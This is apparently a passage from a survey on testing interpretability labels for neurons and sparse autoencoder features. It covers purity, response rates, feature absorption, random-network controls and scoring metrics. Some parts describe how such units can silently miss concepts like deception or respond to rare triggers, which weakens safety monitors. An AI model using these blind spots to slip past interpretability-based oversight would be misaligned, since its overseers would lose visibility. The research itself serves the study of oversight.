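Huang and colleagues were among the first to test for both kinds of error on a large scale. The labels they tested came from a 2023 project in which GPT-4 described about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each label had a score for how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten texts. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, so these were some of the best labels available.

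They made two sets of sentences for each neuron. To find misses, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence. To find false alarms, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

The neurons were active on 64% of the sentences that fitted their labels (which Huang and colleagues call precision), and 50% of their activations were on something that fitted (which they call recall). The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words was not active on magenta.

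The labels had some value, since the match was zero when Huang and colleagues paired the same labels with random neurons. The 50% also depends on how many sentences of each kind went into the test, so it doesn't estimate purity in ordinary text. The 64% response rate is more informative, and it is poor for labels with such high scores.

Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy with an invented neuron that has the label "year 2000 and 2001" but is active only on "2000". The score used five texts on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. The five most active texts all contain "2000", so the error can show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance is

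1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

A label that is half wrong will therefore nearly always get a perfect score. In a test with equal numbers of sentences about each year, the neuron would fail to activate on half of the sentences.

### Features that miss their own concept

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders hoping to find cleaner units than neurons, and Tian and colleagues tested whether the resulting features respond consistently. They avoided labels because a feature's failure to activate on text that fits its label could mean either that the feature is unreliable or that the label is too broad. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that had activated a feature and had it write ten new ones like them. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the instructions produced texts that were less likely to activate the feature.

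The 82 features that responded to half of their texts or fewer were 6% of those with high interpretability scores, and the 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer were 2%. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 probably responded to so few by chance. A feature that responds to 80% of such texts in the long run has about a 3% chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten. Chance can hardly explain the 23, because the same feature would respond to two or fewer less than once in 10,000 tries.

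Bad imitations are also an unlikely explanation, because the human ratings were so close (79% against 83%). The raters didn't know where each passage came from. They judged only one of the 62 missed texts to be unrelated to the feature's real examples, and they rejected all 16 texts written for a different feature, so they weren't approving everything.

The sample of features is a bigger limitation. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features from an autoencoder with about a million, and only 2,061 passed their filters. They dropped features that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the features' own examples to about 20 tokens. The second filter was sensible, since otherwise a miss might only have shown that a text was too short. But the results don't cover rare features or features that depend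 on a long context. Many concepts that matter for safety are rare, and a lie often depends on something said much earlier.

Features from larger autoencoders were less reliable. The average response rate was 92–94% for autoencoders with 65,000 features and 85–87% for those with a million. The rate also fell as size increased in the seven other types of autoencoder that Tian and colleagues tried.

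Part of the explanation may be a process called feature absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that seem to detect a word's first letter. One was active on most words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). But it was inactive on "short", and a different feature that responds to variants of that word was active instead.

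This happens because training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. The most natural description of "short" uses two features, one for the word and one for its first letter. But "short" always begins with S, so the autoencoder can add the information about the letter to the "short" feature and leave the general first-letter feature inactive. This lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

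Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption with made-up data in which they knew the true features. When four features occurred independently, a small autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. When they changed the data so that the second feature occurred only with the first, the autoencoder's unit for the first feature did not activate if the second was present, and its unit for the second carried the information about both. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

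To check that the same thing was happening with "short", they removed the "short" feature and found that the model was much less likely to give S as the first letter. They then deleted the part of that feature that pointed in the direction of a probe for initial S. After that, removing the feature made little difference. So the network still had the information about the first letter, but someone watching only the "starts with S" feature would not have seen it.

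Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in those with fewer active features. Tian and colleagues found lower response rates in the same kinds of autoencoder. The true rate of absorption is probably higher than Chanin and colleagues measured, because they counted only cases in which the general feature did not activate at all and a single narrow feature had by far the largest effect.

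All of this evidence concerns spelling, where it is easy to say which words belong to a concept, but the cause of absorption is more general. A phishing email is always deceptive, so an autoencoder with a feature for phishing could leave its "deception" feature inactive on phishing emails, and readers would be unlikely to guess this from the label. It is therefore risky to assume that a unit will stay inactive only on obscure examples of its concept. It may well stay inactive on familiar ones, because those are common enough to have features of their own.

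### "Reasoning" features and a few inserted words

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and several groups have looked for features that represent this reasoning. They usually compare texts that contain reasoning with texts that don't and pick the features whose activation differs most between the two. Reasoning texts also tend to use words like "wait", "let" and "but" often, so this method could pick a feature that responds to these words rather than to reasoning.

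Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It should be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stay active on reasoning rewritten in a different style.

One study ran the usual comparison in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning texts. In each configuration, it selected the 100 features with the largest differences in activation, found the words that activated each feature most strongly, and inserted a few of those words into ordinary web text, for example three single words at random positions. This significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features in every configuration.

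That range includes increases as small as a *d* of 0.2, and Ma and colleagues used whichever way of inserting the words had the strongest effect on each feature. In the 14 configurations they report in most detail, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect (a *d* of at least 0.8). Inserting the words had about as much effect as the reasoning texts did. The average *d* for inserting words was between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the configuration, while the difference between reasoning and ordinary text used to select these features averaged between 0.7 and 1.0.

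A mathematical model suggests why sparse autoencoders might favour cues. Ma and colleagues describe the network's activations during reasoning as

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of a cue that is the same in every reasoning text, g is everything that varies between texts, spread over many directions, and a and b are the sizes of the two parts. The training penalty shrinks the amount in every direction by a fixed quantity and sets any amount smaller than that quantity to zero. Suppose the two parts are equally large (a = b = 1), the varying part is spread over 100 directions, and the penalty shrinks the amount in each direction by 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The varying part is typically only 0.1 in each direction, so nearly all of it disappears. Measured by squared length, the autoencoder keeps 64% of the cue and about 1% of the varying part.

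Real reasoning is unlikely to be spread so evenly, and Ma and colleagues offer the model as motivation, not proof. But the argument would apply to any concept that takes many forms and is often accompanied by a stock phrase. Deception may be such a concept if the deceptive texts in a test keep using words like "secretly" and "pretended".

Ma and colleagues then examined the features that had hardly responded to the inserted words, up to 20 from each configuration and 248 in total. They used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to generate a hypothesis about what each feature detected and possible counterexamples in up to ten rounds. An ordinary text with the suspected pattern counted as a counterexample if the feature reached half of its highest activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase of reasoning counted if the feature's activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the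 features qualified as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal openings like "We are given".

The word-insertion results seem to me stronger evidence than the zero out of 248. The insertion test measures an average effect over many texts, whereas the second test searches for failures, and a persistent search will find some for almost any unit. Even the features that Tian and colleagues kept, which were fairly common and simple, missed 6–15% of similar texts on average. A feature with a good label could therefore fail to respond to a few paraphrases out of dozens. It would help to know how many features with uncontroversial labels, such as "coffee", would pass the second test.

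Ma and colleagues show that a large difference in a feature's activation between reasoning texts and other texts is poor evidence that the feature represents reasoning. They don't conclude that the models lack representations of reasoning, because their tests don't rule out that a unit responds to a mixture of cues and actual reasoning, or that the information is spread over many features.

### Finding hard negatives automatically

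Hard negatives are difficult to write by hand because someone testing a feature for coffee has to think of including coffins. This isn't practical for thousands of features, so some researchers use the autoencoder to choose the texts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts with up to 50 texts that activate a feature and 50 random texts that don't. It then adds up to 50 hard negatives, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. A language model then predicts from the feature's label alone which of these texts activate the feature.

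The harder texts are a good test of whether a label is too broad. Suppose a feature that responds to espresso is labelled "coffee", and a passage about instant coffee activates a neighbouring feature instead. The model will wrongly predict that the passage activates the espresso feature, a mistake it would be unlikely to make with a random passage about tax law. The method could also catch absorption. The word "short" leaves the "starts with S" feature inactive but activates another feature that partly shares its direction, so the method might select text like this.

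But unlike hand-written hard negatives, these texts may contain the concept, since "short" does start with S. They also can't be false alarms, because the feature is inactive on all of them by design. A text about coffins could show that the "coffee" feature is also active on "coffin" only if it were among the 50 activating texts, which depends on how often coffins come up in ordinary writing compared with everything else that activates the feature.

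## Sampling what activates the unit in natural data

To find out what else activates a "coffee" feature, a researcher can run the network on a large amount of ordinary text and read the places where the feature is active. If mentions of coffins activate it often enough, they will turn up even if the researcher hadn't thought to test them. The share of these places that contain the concept also directly estimates the feature's purity in that kind of text, which a test with equal numbers of chosen inputs can't do.

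The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the network on a large collection of natural text and record the unit's activation on every token.
2. Keep the places where the activation is above a chosen threshold.
3. Draw a sample of them.
4. Have a person or a language model judge whether each one contains the concept.
5. Do the same for random passages from the collection, to find out how common the concept is anyway.

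Without the last step, the result is hard to interpret. A purity of 30% is far above chance if one passage in a thousand contains the concept, but no better than chance if 30% of passages do.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

To save time, researchers have often read only the ten or twenty passages that activate a unit most. This can be very misleading, as the invented numbers below illustrate. They describe a unit labeled "blackmail", whose activation ranges from 0 to 10 and which is active in 50,000 passages of a collection.

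| Activation | Passages | Share about blackmail | Passages about blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 98% | 98 |
| 6 to 8 | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| 4 to 6 | 1,500 | 60% | 900 |
| 2 to 4 | 8,000 | 20% | 1,600 |
| 0 to 2 | 40,000 | 3% | 1,200 |
| All | 50,000 | 8.3% | 4,158 |

The twenty strongest examples all fall in the top band, and probably at most one of them is not about blackmail. Blackmail would appear in 54% of passages sampled equally from every band, but in 8.3% of passages sampled at random from all 50,000. The second figure is the unit's purity if any activation above zero counts.

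Sampling by band is still worthwhile because a random sample of 500 passages would include about one from the top band, too few to assess strong activations. The researcher can instead read 100 passages from each band and weight each band's result by the total number of passages in that band. This gives estimates of purity overall and for each band.

Weak activations have less effect on the model's output, but there are a great many of them. Weighting each passage by its activation, taken as the middle of its band, only raises the purity to 18%. Raising the threshold to 6 gives a purity of 92%, but the unit then catches only 458 of the 4,158 passages about blackmail, or 11%, and that total excludes any on which it was never active. Anyone who quotes the purity above a high threshold should therefore also report how much of the concept the unit still catches there.

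### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about relying on the examples that most activate a unit in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of the language model Google released in 2018. They took about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten in each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who saw only the Quora questions would have had good reason to call this a neuron for songs.

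Other neurons gave similar results to neuron 221. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists of top sentences, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had no reason to think were meaningful. The samples were small, with 25 lists for neurons and 33 for random directions, but both percentages are far above the 14% for random sentences.

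The main explanation is geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction are likely to be close together and to resemble each other, even if the direction doesn't represent what they have in common. Each of the four collections occupies its own region of BERT's activations, so the sentences furthest in a given direction tend to share a different pattern in each collection. Some of the patterns may also have been imaginary, since one annotator found a pattern for 56% of directions and another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

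Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested the whole range of activation. They divided the sentences in each collection into five groups, from a neuron's lowest activation to its highest, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs. It happened for 23–30% of pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in four collections at once, so some neurons had a stable relationship to certain words, but the strongest examples from one collection would not have been enough to identify which ones.

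### Arabic script, tested in both directions

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model, and one of its features seemed to respond to Arabic script. This feature was convenient to study because a computer can recognise Arabic characters, so nobody had to judge millions of passages by hand.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Purity rose with activation, from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. These figures also show how selective the feature is. If r is its response rate and f is its rate of false alarms, then rearranging the formula for purity gives

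r / f = (0.81 / 0.19) / (0.0013 / 0.9987) ≈ 3,300

In natural text, about one in five of the feature's activations was on something other than Arabic script, even though the feature was about 3,300 times as likely to be active on a token of Arabic script as on any other token. A test with 100 random tokens of other text would almost certainly have produced no false alarms, and the researchers would have put the feature's purity at 100%.

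Some of that fifth may come from errors in the automatic check, which counted shared characters such as punctuation as non-Arabic even within Arabic sentences. The same team had this problem with a feature for DNA sequences. When they read examples where the feature and the check differed, the feature was nearly always correct. The check had missed DNA sequences that contained spaces or punctuation.

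The researchers also looked for Arabic text that didn't activate the Arabic feature. The feature was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. When a character was split into more than one token, the feature typically responded only to the last one. These gaps lower its response rate on single tokens, but they would matter much less for judging whether a whole passage is in Arabic.

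To find out how typical such features were, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. The examples were spread evenly across the range of activation, because the team had noticed that neurons often look consistent in their strongest examples but mixed in weaker ones. The median score out of 14 was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't guess what the neuron responded to.

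### A language model as the judge

No simple program can recognise a discussion of neuroscience the way it can recognise Arabic characters. When Templeton and colleagues moved on to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, judge how well a feature's description fitted the text on which it was active:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
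| 1 | It is vaguely related, or related only to text further away |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the active text, or related to text nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the active text |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined about 1,000 activations for each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. All the strongly activating inputs fitted the features' descriptions very well, and the fit got worse as activation fell. For example, the transit feature was strongly active on trains, tunnels and even wormholes, but weakly active on instructions about which holes to use for particular machine parts.

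Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for the weak activations, with different consequences for the label. If the feature is weakly active on ideas related to the concept, as the bridge feature seems to be on other landmarks, the label is too narrow. If activation strength reflects the model's confidence that the concept is present, the label is fine and a weak activation means the concept may be present. The weak activations might also be interference from other features or a flaw in the autoencoder, in which case ignoring them does little harm. Templeton and colleagues lean towards ignoring the weakest ones. They report that setting these to zero can make features more specific without making the autoencoder's reconstructions much worse.

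Using the scores to measure purity requires deciding whether a 2 counts as a match. A passage about a different suspension bridge might well get a 2, which would be good enough for someone browsing features but a false positive for someone who needs to find the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues also chose the four features for their simple interpretations, and they don't claim that these features are typical.

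They therefore compared random features with random neurons as well. The features scored significantly higher on the same scale, and when Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions of 100 of each and used them to predict activations, it was more accurate for the features. Most features also didn't closely match any single neuron, since 82% had a correlation of 0.3 or less with even the most similar one. This is good evidence that the autoencoder found more consistent units than the network's own neurons. But neurons are a weak comparison, and scoring higher than them doesn't show that any particular feature is pure enough to rely on.

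Templeton and colleagues had little evidence on response rates beyond the Wikipedia sentences about the bridge. They explain that it is hard to produce text about an abstract concept without biasing the choice of examples. Tian and colleagues later approached this problem with generated texts. Natural data isn't an easy solution, because if one passage in a thousand contains the concept, a researcher has to read about 100,000 passages to find 100 instances of it, including ones on which the unit was inactive.

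### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Even a sample that covers the whole range of activation may reveal more about the text than about the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They also trained sparse autoencoders on copies of these models in which they had replaced the parameters with random numbers, leaving the copies unable to do anything useful with language.

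For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 features. It then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. With the largest model Heap and colleagues studied, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained version. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector in place of every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to the level of guessing.

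The control suggests that the high scores come from features that respond to a single word, which are very easy to label. An autoencoder can find such features even in a random network, because the network starts with a fixed vector for each word and its layers scramble that vector without erasing it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but tended to stay low in the random copies.

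The labels can still be accurate despite this result. If a feature in a random network is active on the word "nature" and on nothing else, then "nature" is an accurate label and the feature's purity is 100%. But the network has learned nothing about nature, so neither the label nor the purity is evidence that the network uses the feature to represent anything.

Anthropic's team had run a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the parameters of their one-layer model. They also found many features for single words in the shuffled model, but they couldn't make sense of most of the others, and they concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone would have. The two results are compatible. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for random copies of their smaller models, and they don't deny that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks. They object to treating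 a high average score as proof of it.

In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. They gave each feature a random decoder direction and let training move it only a limited distance. A language model then used each feature's label to separate 50 texts that activated the feature from 50 random ones. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 90% when it used labels for an ordinary autoencoder's features.

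That comparison is less damaging than it looks. The limit allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Training could also change the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 70%. Their results do show that this kind of score is a poor way to tell a good autoencoder from a mediocre one, and they present the results as a criticism of the scores rather than of sparse autoencoders.

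### Ruling out chance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some passed by chance, and they hadn't corrected for this. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has a similar problem and needs similar safeguards.

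A researcher who searches many units for one that responds to a concept may find some that match only by chance. Suppose 5% of passages contain the concept, and the researcher reads ten randomly chosen passages that activate each unit. About one in a thousand units unrelated to the concept will still have it in at least four of their ten passages, so an autoencoder with a million features could have about a thousand such units. Drawing a second sample for the units that pass would rule out nearly all of these, because the concept would appear in only about 5% of their new passages.

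Fresh data doesn't help with the features of random networks, which would pass every time. For these, Méloux and colleagues propose a hypothesis test. The researcher applies the same method to B copies of the network with random parameters and counts how many of them do at least as well as the trained network. The p-value, which estimates how often a random network would do this well, is

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

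With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the trained network must beat all 20 to pass at the usual 5% level.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes for BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Presumably a random network preserves enough information about words like "terrible" for a probe to use. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. A layer can fail because just one of the 20 copies scores well by chance, so a failure doesn't prove that training added nothing. In the reviews experiment, the trained network's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers but never became significant.

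They consider passing such a test only a minimum. The deeper problem is that several explanations may fit the same data equally well, so the evidence doesn't identify any one of them. They want researchers to state which alternatives they compared and report how uncertain the result is, as in a clinical trial.

Some researchers respond that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is useful. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability has had practical successes without a guarantee of uniqueness, such as when concepts from a chess program helped grandmasters improve. But they argue that a theory of what the evidence identifies helps predict when a success will carry over to new conditions. This seems right for safety monitors, which have to work on inputs that nobody has tested. A spam monitor that somebody checks every week can probably do without the theory.

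### Rare triggers, inseparable concepts and new data

If a researcher reads 1,000 of the unit's activations, sampled at random from a collection of text, and finds the concept in all of them, they can be 95% confident that the concept is missing from fewer than 0.3% of the unit's activations in that collection. This strongly supports the claim that the unit is active mainly for the concept. It can't establish that the unit is active only for the concept, because the collection may not contain some of the unit's other triggers. A trigger that occurs in one passage in ten million has about a 90% chance of being absent from a collection of a million passages. A service that handles 100 million messages a day would receive it about ten times daily, and more often if somebody used it on purpose.

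Some units never activate in the sample. In the largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of the features were inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens. They regard these as dead features that better training might prevent. Most are probably useless, but the sample alone isn't enough to tell a useless feature from one that responds to something extremely rare.

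A larger sample helps with rare triggers but not with concepts that always occur together. If every refusal in a collection of customer service chats includes an apology and no other message does, a unit that is active on all the refusals has the same purity and response rate for "refusal" as for "apology", however many chats the researcher reads. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. To separate the two concepts, the researcher has to go back to writing inputs, such as a refusal without an apology.

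Purity can also change when the unit is used on different data. The Arabic feature was 81% pure in data where 0.13% of the tokens were in Arabic script. On a service where only one token in 100,000 is in Arabic script, the same firing rates would give a purity of about 3%. The false alarm rate would probably change too, because researchers mostly sample from web pages and books, while a deployed model may mostly process source code, private messages or the output of other programs. A company can repeat the procedure on its own traffic, but would have to keep repeating it as its customers and their uses of the model change.

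## Scores that combine both directions

A unit's purity or its response rate can be perfect even when its label is wrong, so several scores combine the two.

### The "pet" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with their imaginary neuron, which activates on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right label is "pet", but "animal" gets perfect purity, and "dog" gets a perfect response rate because both dogs activate the neuron. Relying on purity alone could therefore lead to a label that is too broad, and relying on the response rate alone could lead to one that is too narrow.

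To combine the two, count four kinds of input. Hits contain the concept and activate the unit, misses contain it and don't, false alarms activate the unit without containing it, and correct silences do neither. Intersection over union (IoU) is the share of hits among all inputs that have the concept, activate the unit, or both:

IoU = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

F1 is the harmonic mean of purity and response rate:

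F1 = 2 · purity · response rate / (purity + response rate)

As *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains, a harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. If a unit has a response rate of 100% and a purity of 1%, their ordinary average is 50.5%, but their harmonic mean, F1, is 2%. F1 also equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank labels in the same order.

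Correlation measures whether activation and concept rise and fall together. If both are yes-or-no, it is

(hits · silences − misses · false alarms) / √[(hits + misses)(hits + false alarms)(silences + misses)(silences + false alarms)]

It can also use the strength of each activation, which IoU and F1 discard when they apply a threshold.

| Label for the neuron | Purity | Response rate | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
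|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

Only "pet" gets a perfect combined score. (Correlation is undefined for "animal" because all six pictures show one, so there is nothing for the activations to vary with.)

A score that combines the two numbers still depends on how common the concept is. The invented unit that fires on 95% of inputs with the concept and 1% of those without has an F1 of 0.97 in the balanced test. In ordinary text, where one passage in a thousand contains the concept, its F1 is 0.16. A high F1 from a balanced test is therefore no better evidence about ordinary text than a high purity from the same test.

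### Two checks on the scores

Researchers have used many other scores, often without explaining their choice. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all the evaluations in 19 earlier studies compare a unit's activation on each input with whether that input fits the label. One such evaluation, perhaps the most common, asks people whether a label fits a neuron's strongest examples, which measures only purity. Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scores, including some standard statistical ones that the earlier studies hadn't used.

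The test starts from a correct label and makes it worse in two ways. The missing-labels check deletes half of the "fits" entries at random, so the label becomes too narrow and leaves out inputs that activate the unit. The extra-labels check adds "fits" entries at random until there are twice as many, so the label becomes too broad and implies that the unit responds to inputs that leave it inactive. A sound score should fall by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in each check. The first check tests whether a score penalizes omission, and the second tests whether it penalizes falsity.

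They ran both checks in eight settings. Six used image models, with output neurons, hidden neurons, neurons trained to represent particular concepts, and probes for the features of birds. The other two used the neurons in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL that predict the 500 most common tokens. They also simulated units that match their concept exactly, for concepts present in anywhere from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in every check.

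| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 98.7% | 0% |
| Response rate | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| **IoU** | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| **F1** | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| **AUPRC** | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| **Cosine similarity** | 99.5% | 99.3% |
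| **Correlation** | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The table gives the averages for the real units. The five scores in bold passed, two others were borderline, and eleven failed. AUPRC summarises purity and response rate over a range of thresholds, and cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting each list's average. Purity can't fall when a label gets broader, so it failed the extra-labels check completely. The response rate stays roughly the same when entries are deleted at random, so it fell for about half the units by chance.

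IoU and F1 did worse than their averages on the output neurons of a model trained to recognise places, where they fell for only 57% of units in the missing-labels check. A very high threshold could explain this. Suppose 1,000 inputs contain a concept and the unit counts as active on ten of them and no other inputs. IoU is then 10/1,000, or 0.0100. With half of the labels missing, it is about 5/505, or 0.0099, which is too small a drop to count.

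Random deletions and additions may not resemble the mistakes people make, so the researchers repeated the checks on image classes with real broader and narrower categories. The same five scores fell for at least 91% of units. For the hidden neurons, which have no known function, the researchers treated the label with the highest IoU as correct, which probably gave IoU and F1 an advantage in those two settings.

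### Why rarity defeats the other scores

Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 inputs, out of 100,000, that contain a concept, and its label covers those inputs plus another 100. Half of what the label covers is wrong, yet accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and unit agree, is still 99.9%. AUC, the chance that an input that activates the unit fits the label better than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half, is 0.9995, because the label fits only 0.1% of the inputs on which the unit is inactive. Both scores depend mostly on the 99,900 inputs that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. IoU falls to 0.5, F1 to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71, and these scores would be about the same if the concept and the wrongly labeled inputs were both ten times rarer.

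Most of the failing scores do well when concepts are common. More of them passed on the bird images, where every concept appears in at least 5% of images. Accuracy and AUC are particularly unsuitable for sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to activate rarely.

Rarity also explains why correlation failed when the researchers calculated it from 25 of the strongest examples and 25 random ones. The project whose labels Huang and colleagues tested used a similar mixture, as did Anthropic's early work on sparse autoencoders. A few random inputs will rarely include one that the label wrongly covers, as with the neuron labelled "year 2000 and 2001". In the simulation where the concept was present in one input in a thousand, the score detected the extra labels only 2.7% of the time.

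Scores based on generated inputs have the opposite bias. Typically, a model generates pictures of dogs, and the researcher compares the unit's activation on them with its activation on an ordinary collection, which is treated as containing no dogs although it contains some. These missing labels would unfairly lower a score such as F1, so researchers have preferred scores that they barely affect, such as the difference in average activation. But such scores also fail to detect a label that is too narrow. The "pet" neuron would do almost as well with the label "dog" as with "pet", because cats are too rare in the collection to raise the average activation there much. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using generated inputs only for the response rate, measuring purity on existing data, and combining the two, as Huang and colleagues did.

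### Units whose function is known

A score can pass both checks and still be poor. Adding 1 to every activation of a neuron doesn't change what the neuron detects, but when the researchers did this to some neurons, cosine similarity's performance at picking out correct labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The other scores were unaffected.

Those figures come from a more direct test. An image classifier's output neuron for "lizard" has a known function because training ties it to that class. The researchers scored every pairing of such a neuron with a candidate label and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. The result is 1 if they all do and close to 0 for guessing. Averaged over ten settings, correlation got 0.88, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81, the response rate alone 0.80, and purity alone 0.67. Correlation computed from the strongest and random examples got 0.66, no better than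 purity.

Purity did badly mainly when broad labels were available. With 1,000 specific image classes as candidates, it scored 0.999. Adding broader categories, along with neurons for them, lowered its score to 0.083, while correlation still scored 0.94. So purity alone may be adequate for choosing among labels that don't overlap, but language models often write overlapping labels for features.

Even correlation scored only 0.47 for the bird probes, and output neurons may differ systematically from hidden units. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this work a good starting point that lacks rigorous theory. Its method produces a set of plausible labels with a statistical guarantee, which seems to reflect the evidence better than a single label when several score nearly the same.

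### What a combined score costs

To measure purity, people need to judge only the inputs that activate the unit. A combined score also requires judgements about inputs that don't, and a small random sample may be useless. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have about a 90% chance of containing none that activate it.

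Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three people judge all 50,000 test images for one neuron and one label would cost about $600. They reduced this to $0.72 by mostly showing people images that activated the neuron strongly and that a cheap image model classified as containing the concept. They then weighted each image to correct for its chance of selection. The mixture of strongest and random examples lacks this correction.

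Rater error was a further difficulty, since individual raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain a concept, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with the image model's estimate, so that a single "yes" had little effect when the image was unlikely to contain the concept.

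The study used this method to compare five ways of writing labels on 200 random neurons from two image models. The best had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others had between 0.12 and 0.16. Methods that had language models describe the strongest examples tended to produce labels too specific to cover weaker activations. The correlations are probably low partly because of rating errors and partly because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no single-concept label can fit. Sparse autoencoder features might score higher, but the study didn't test any.

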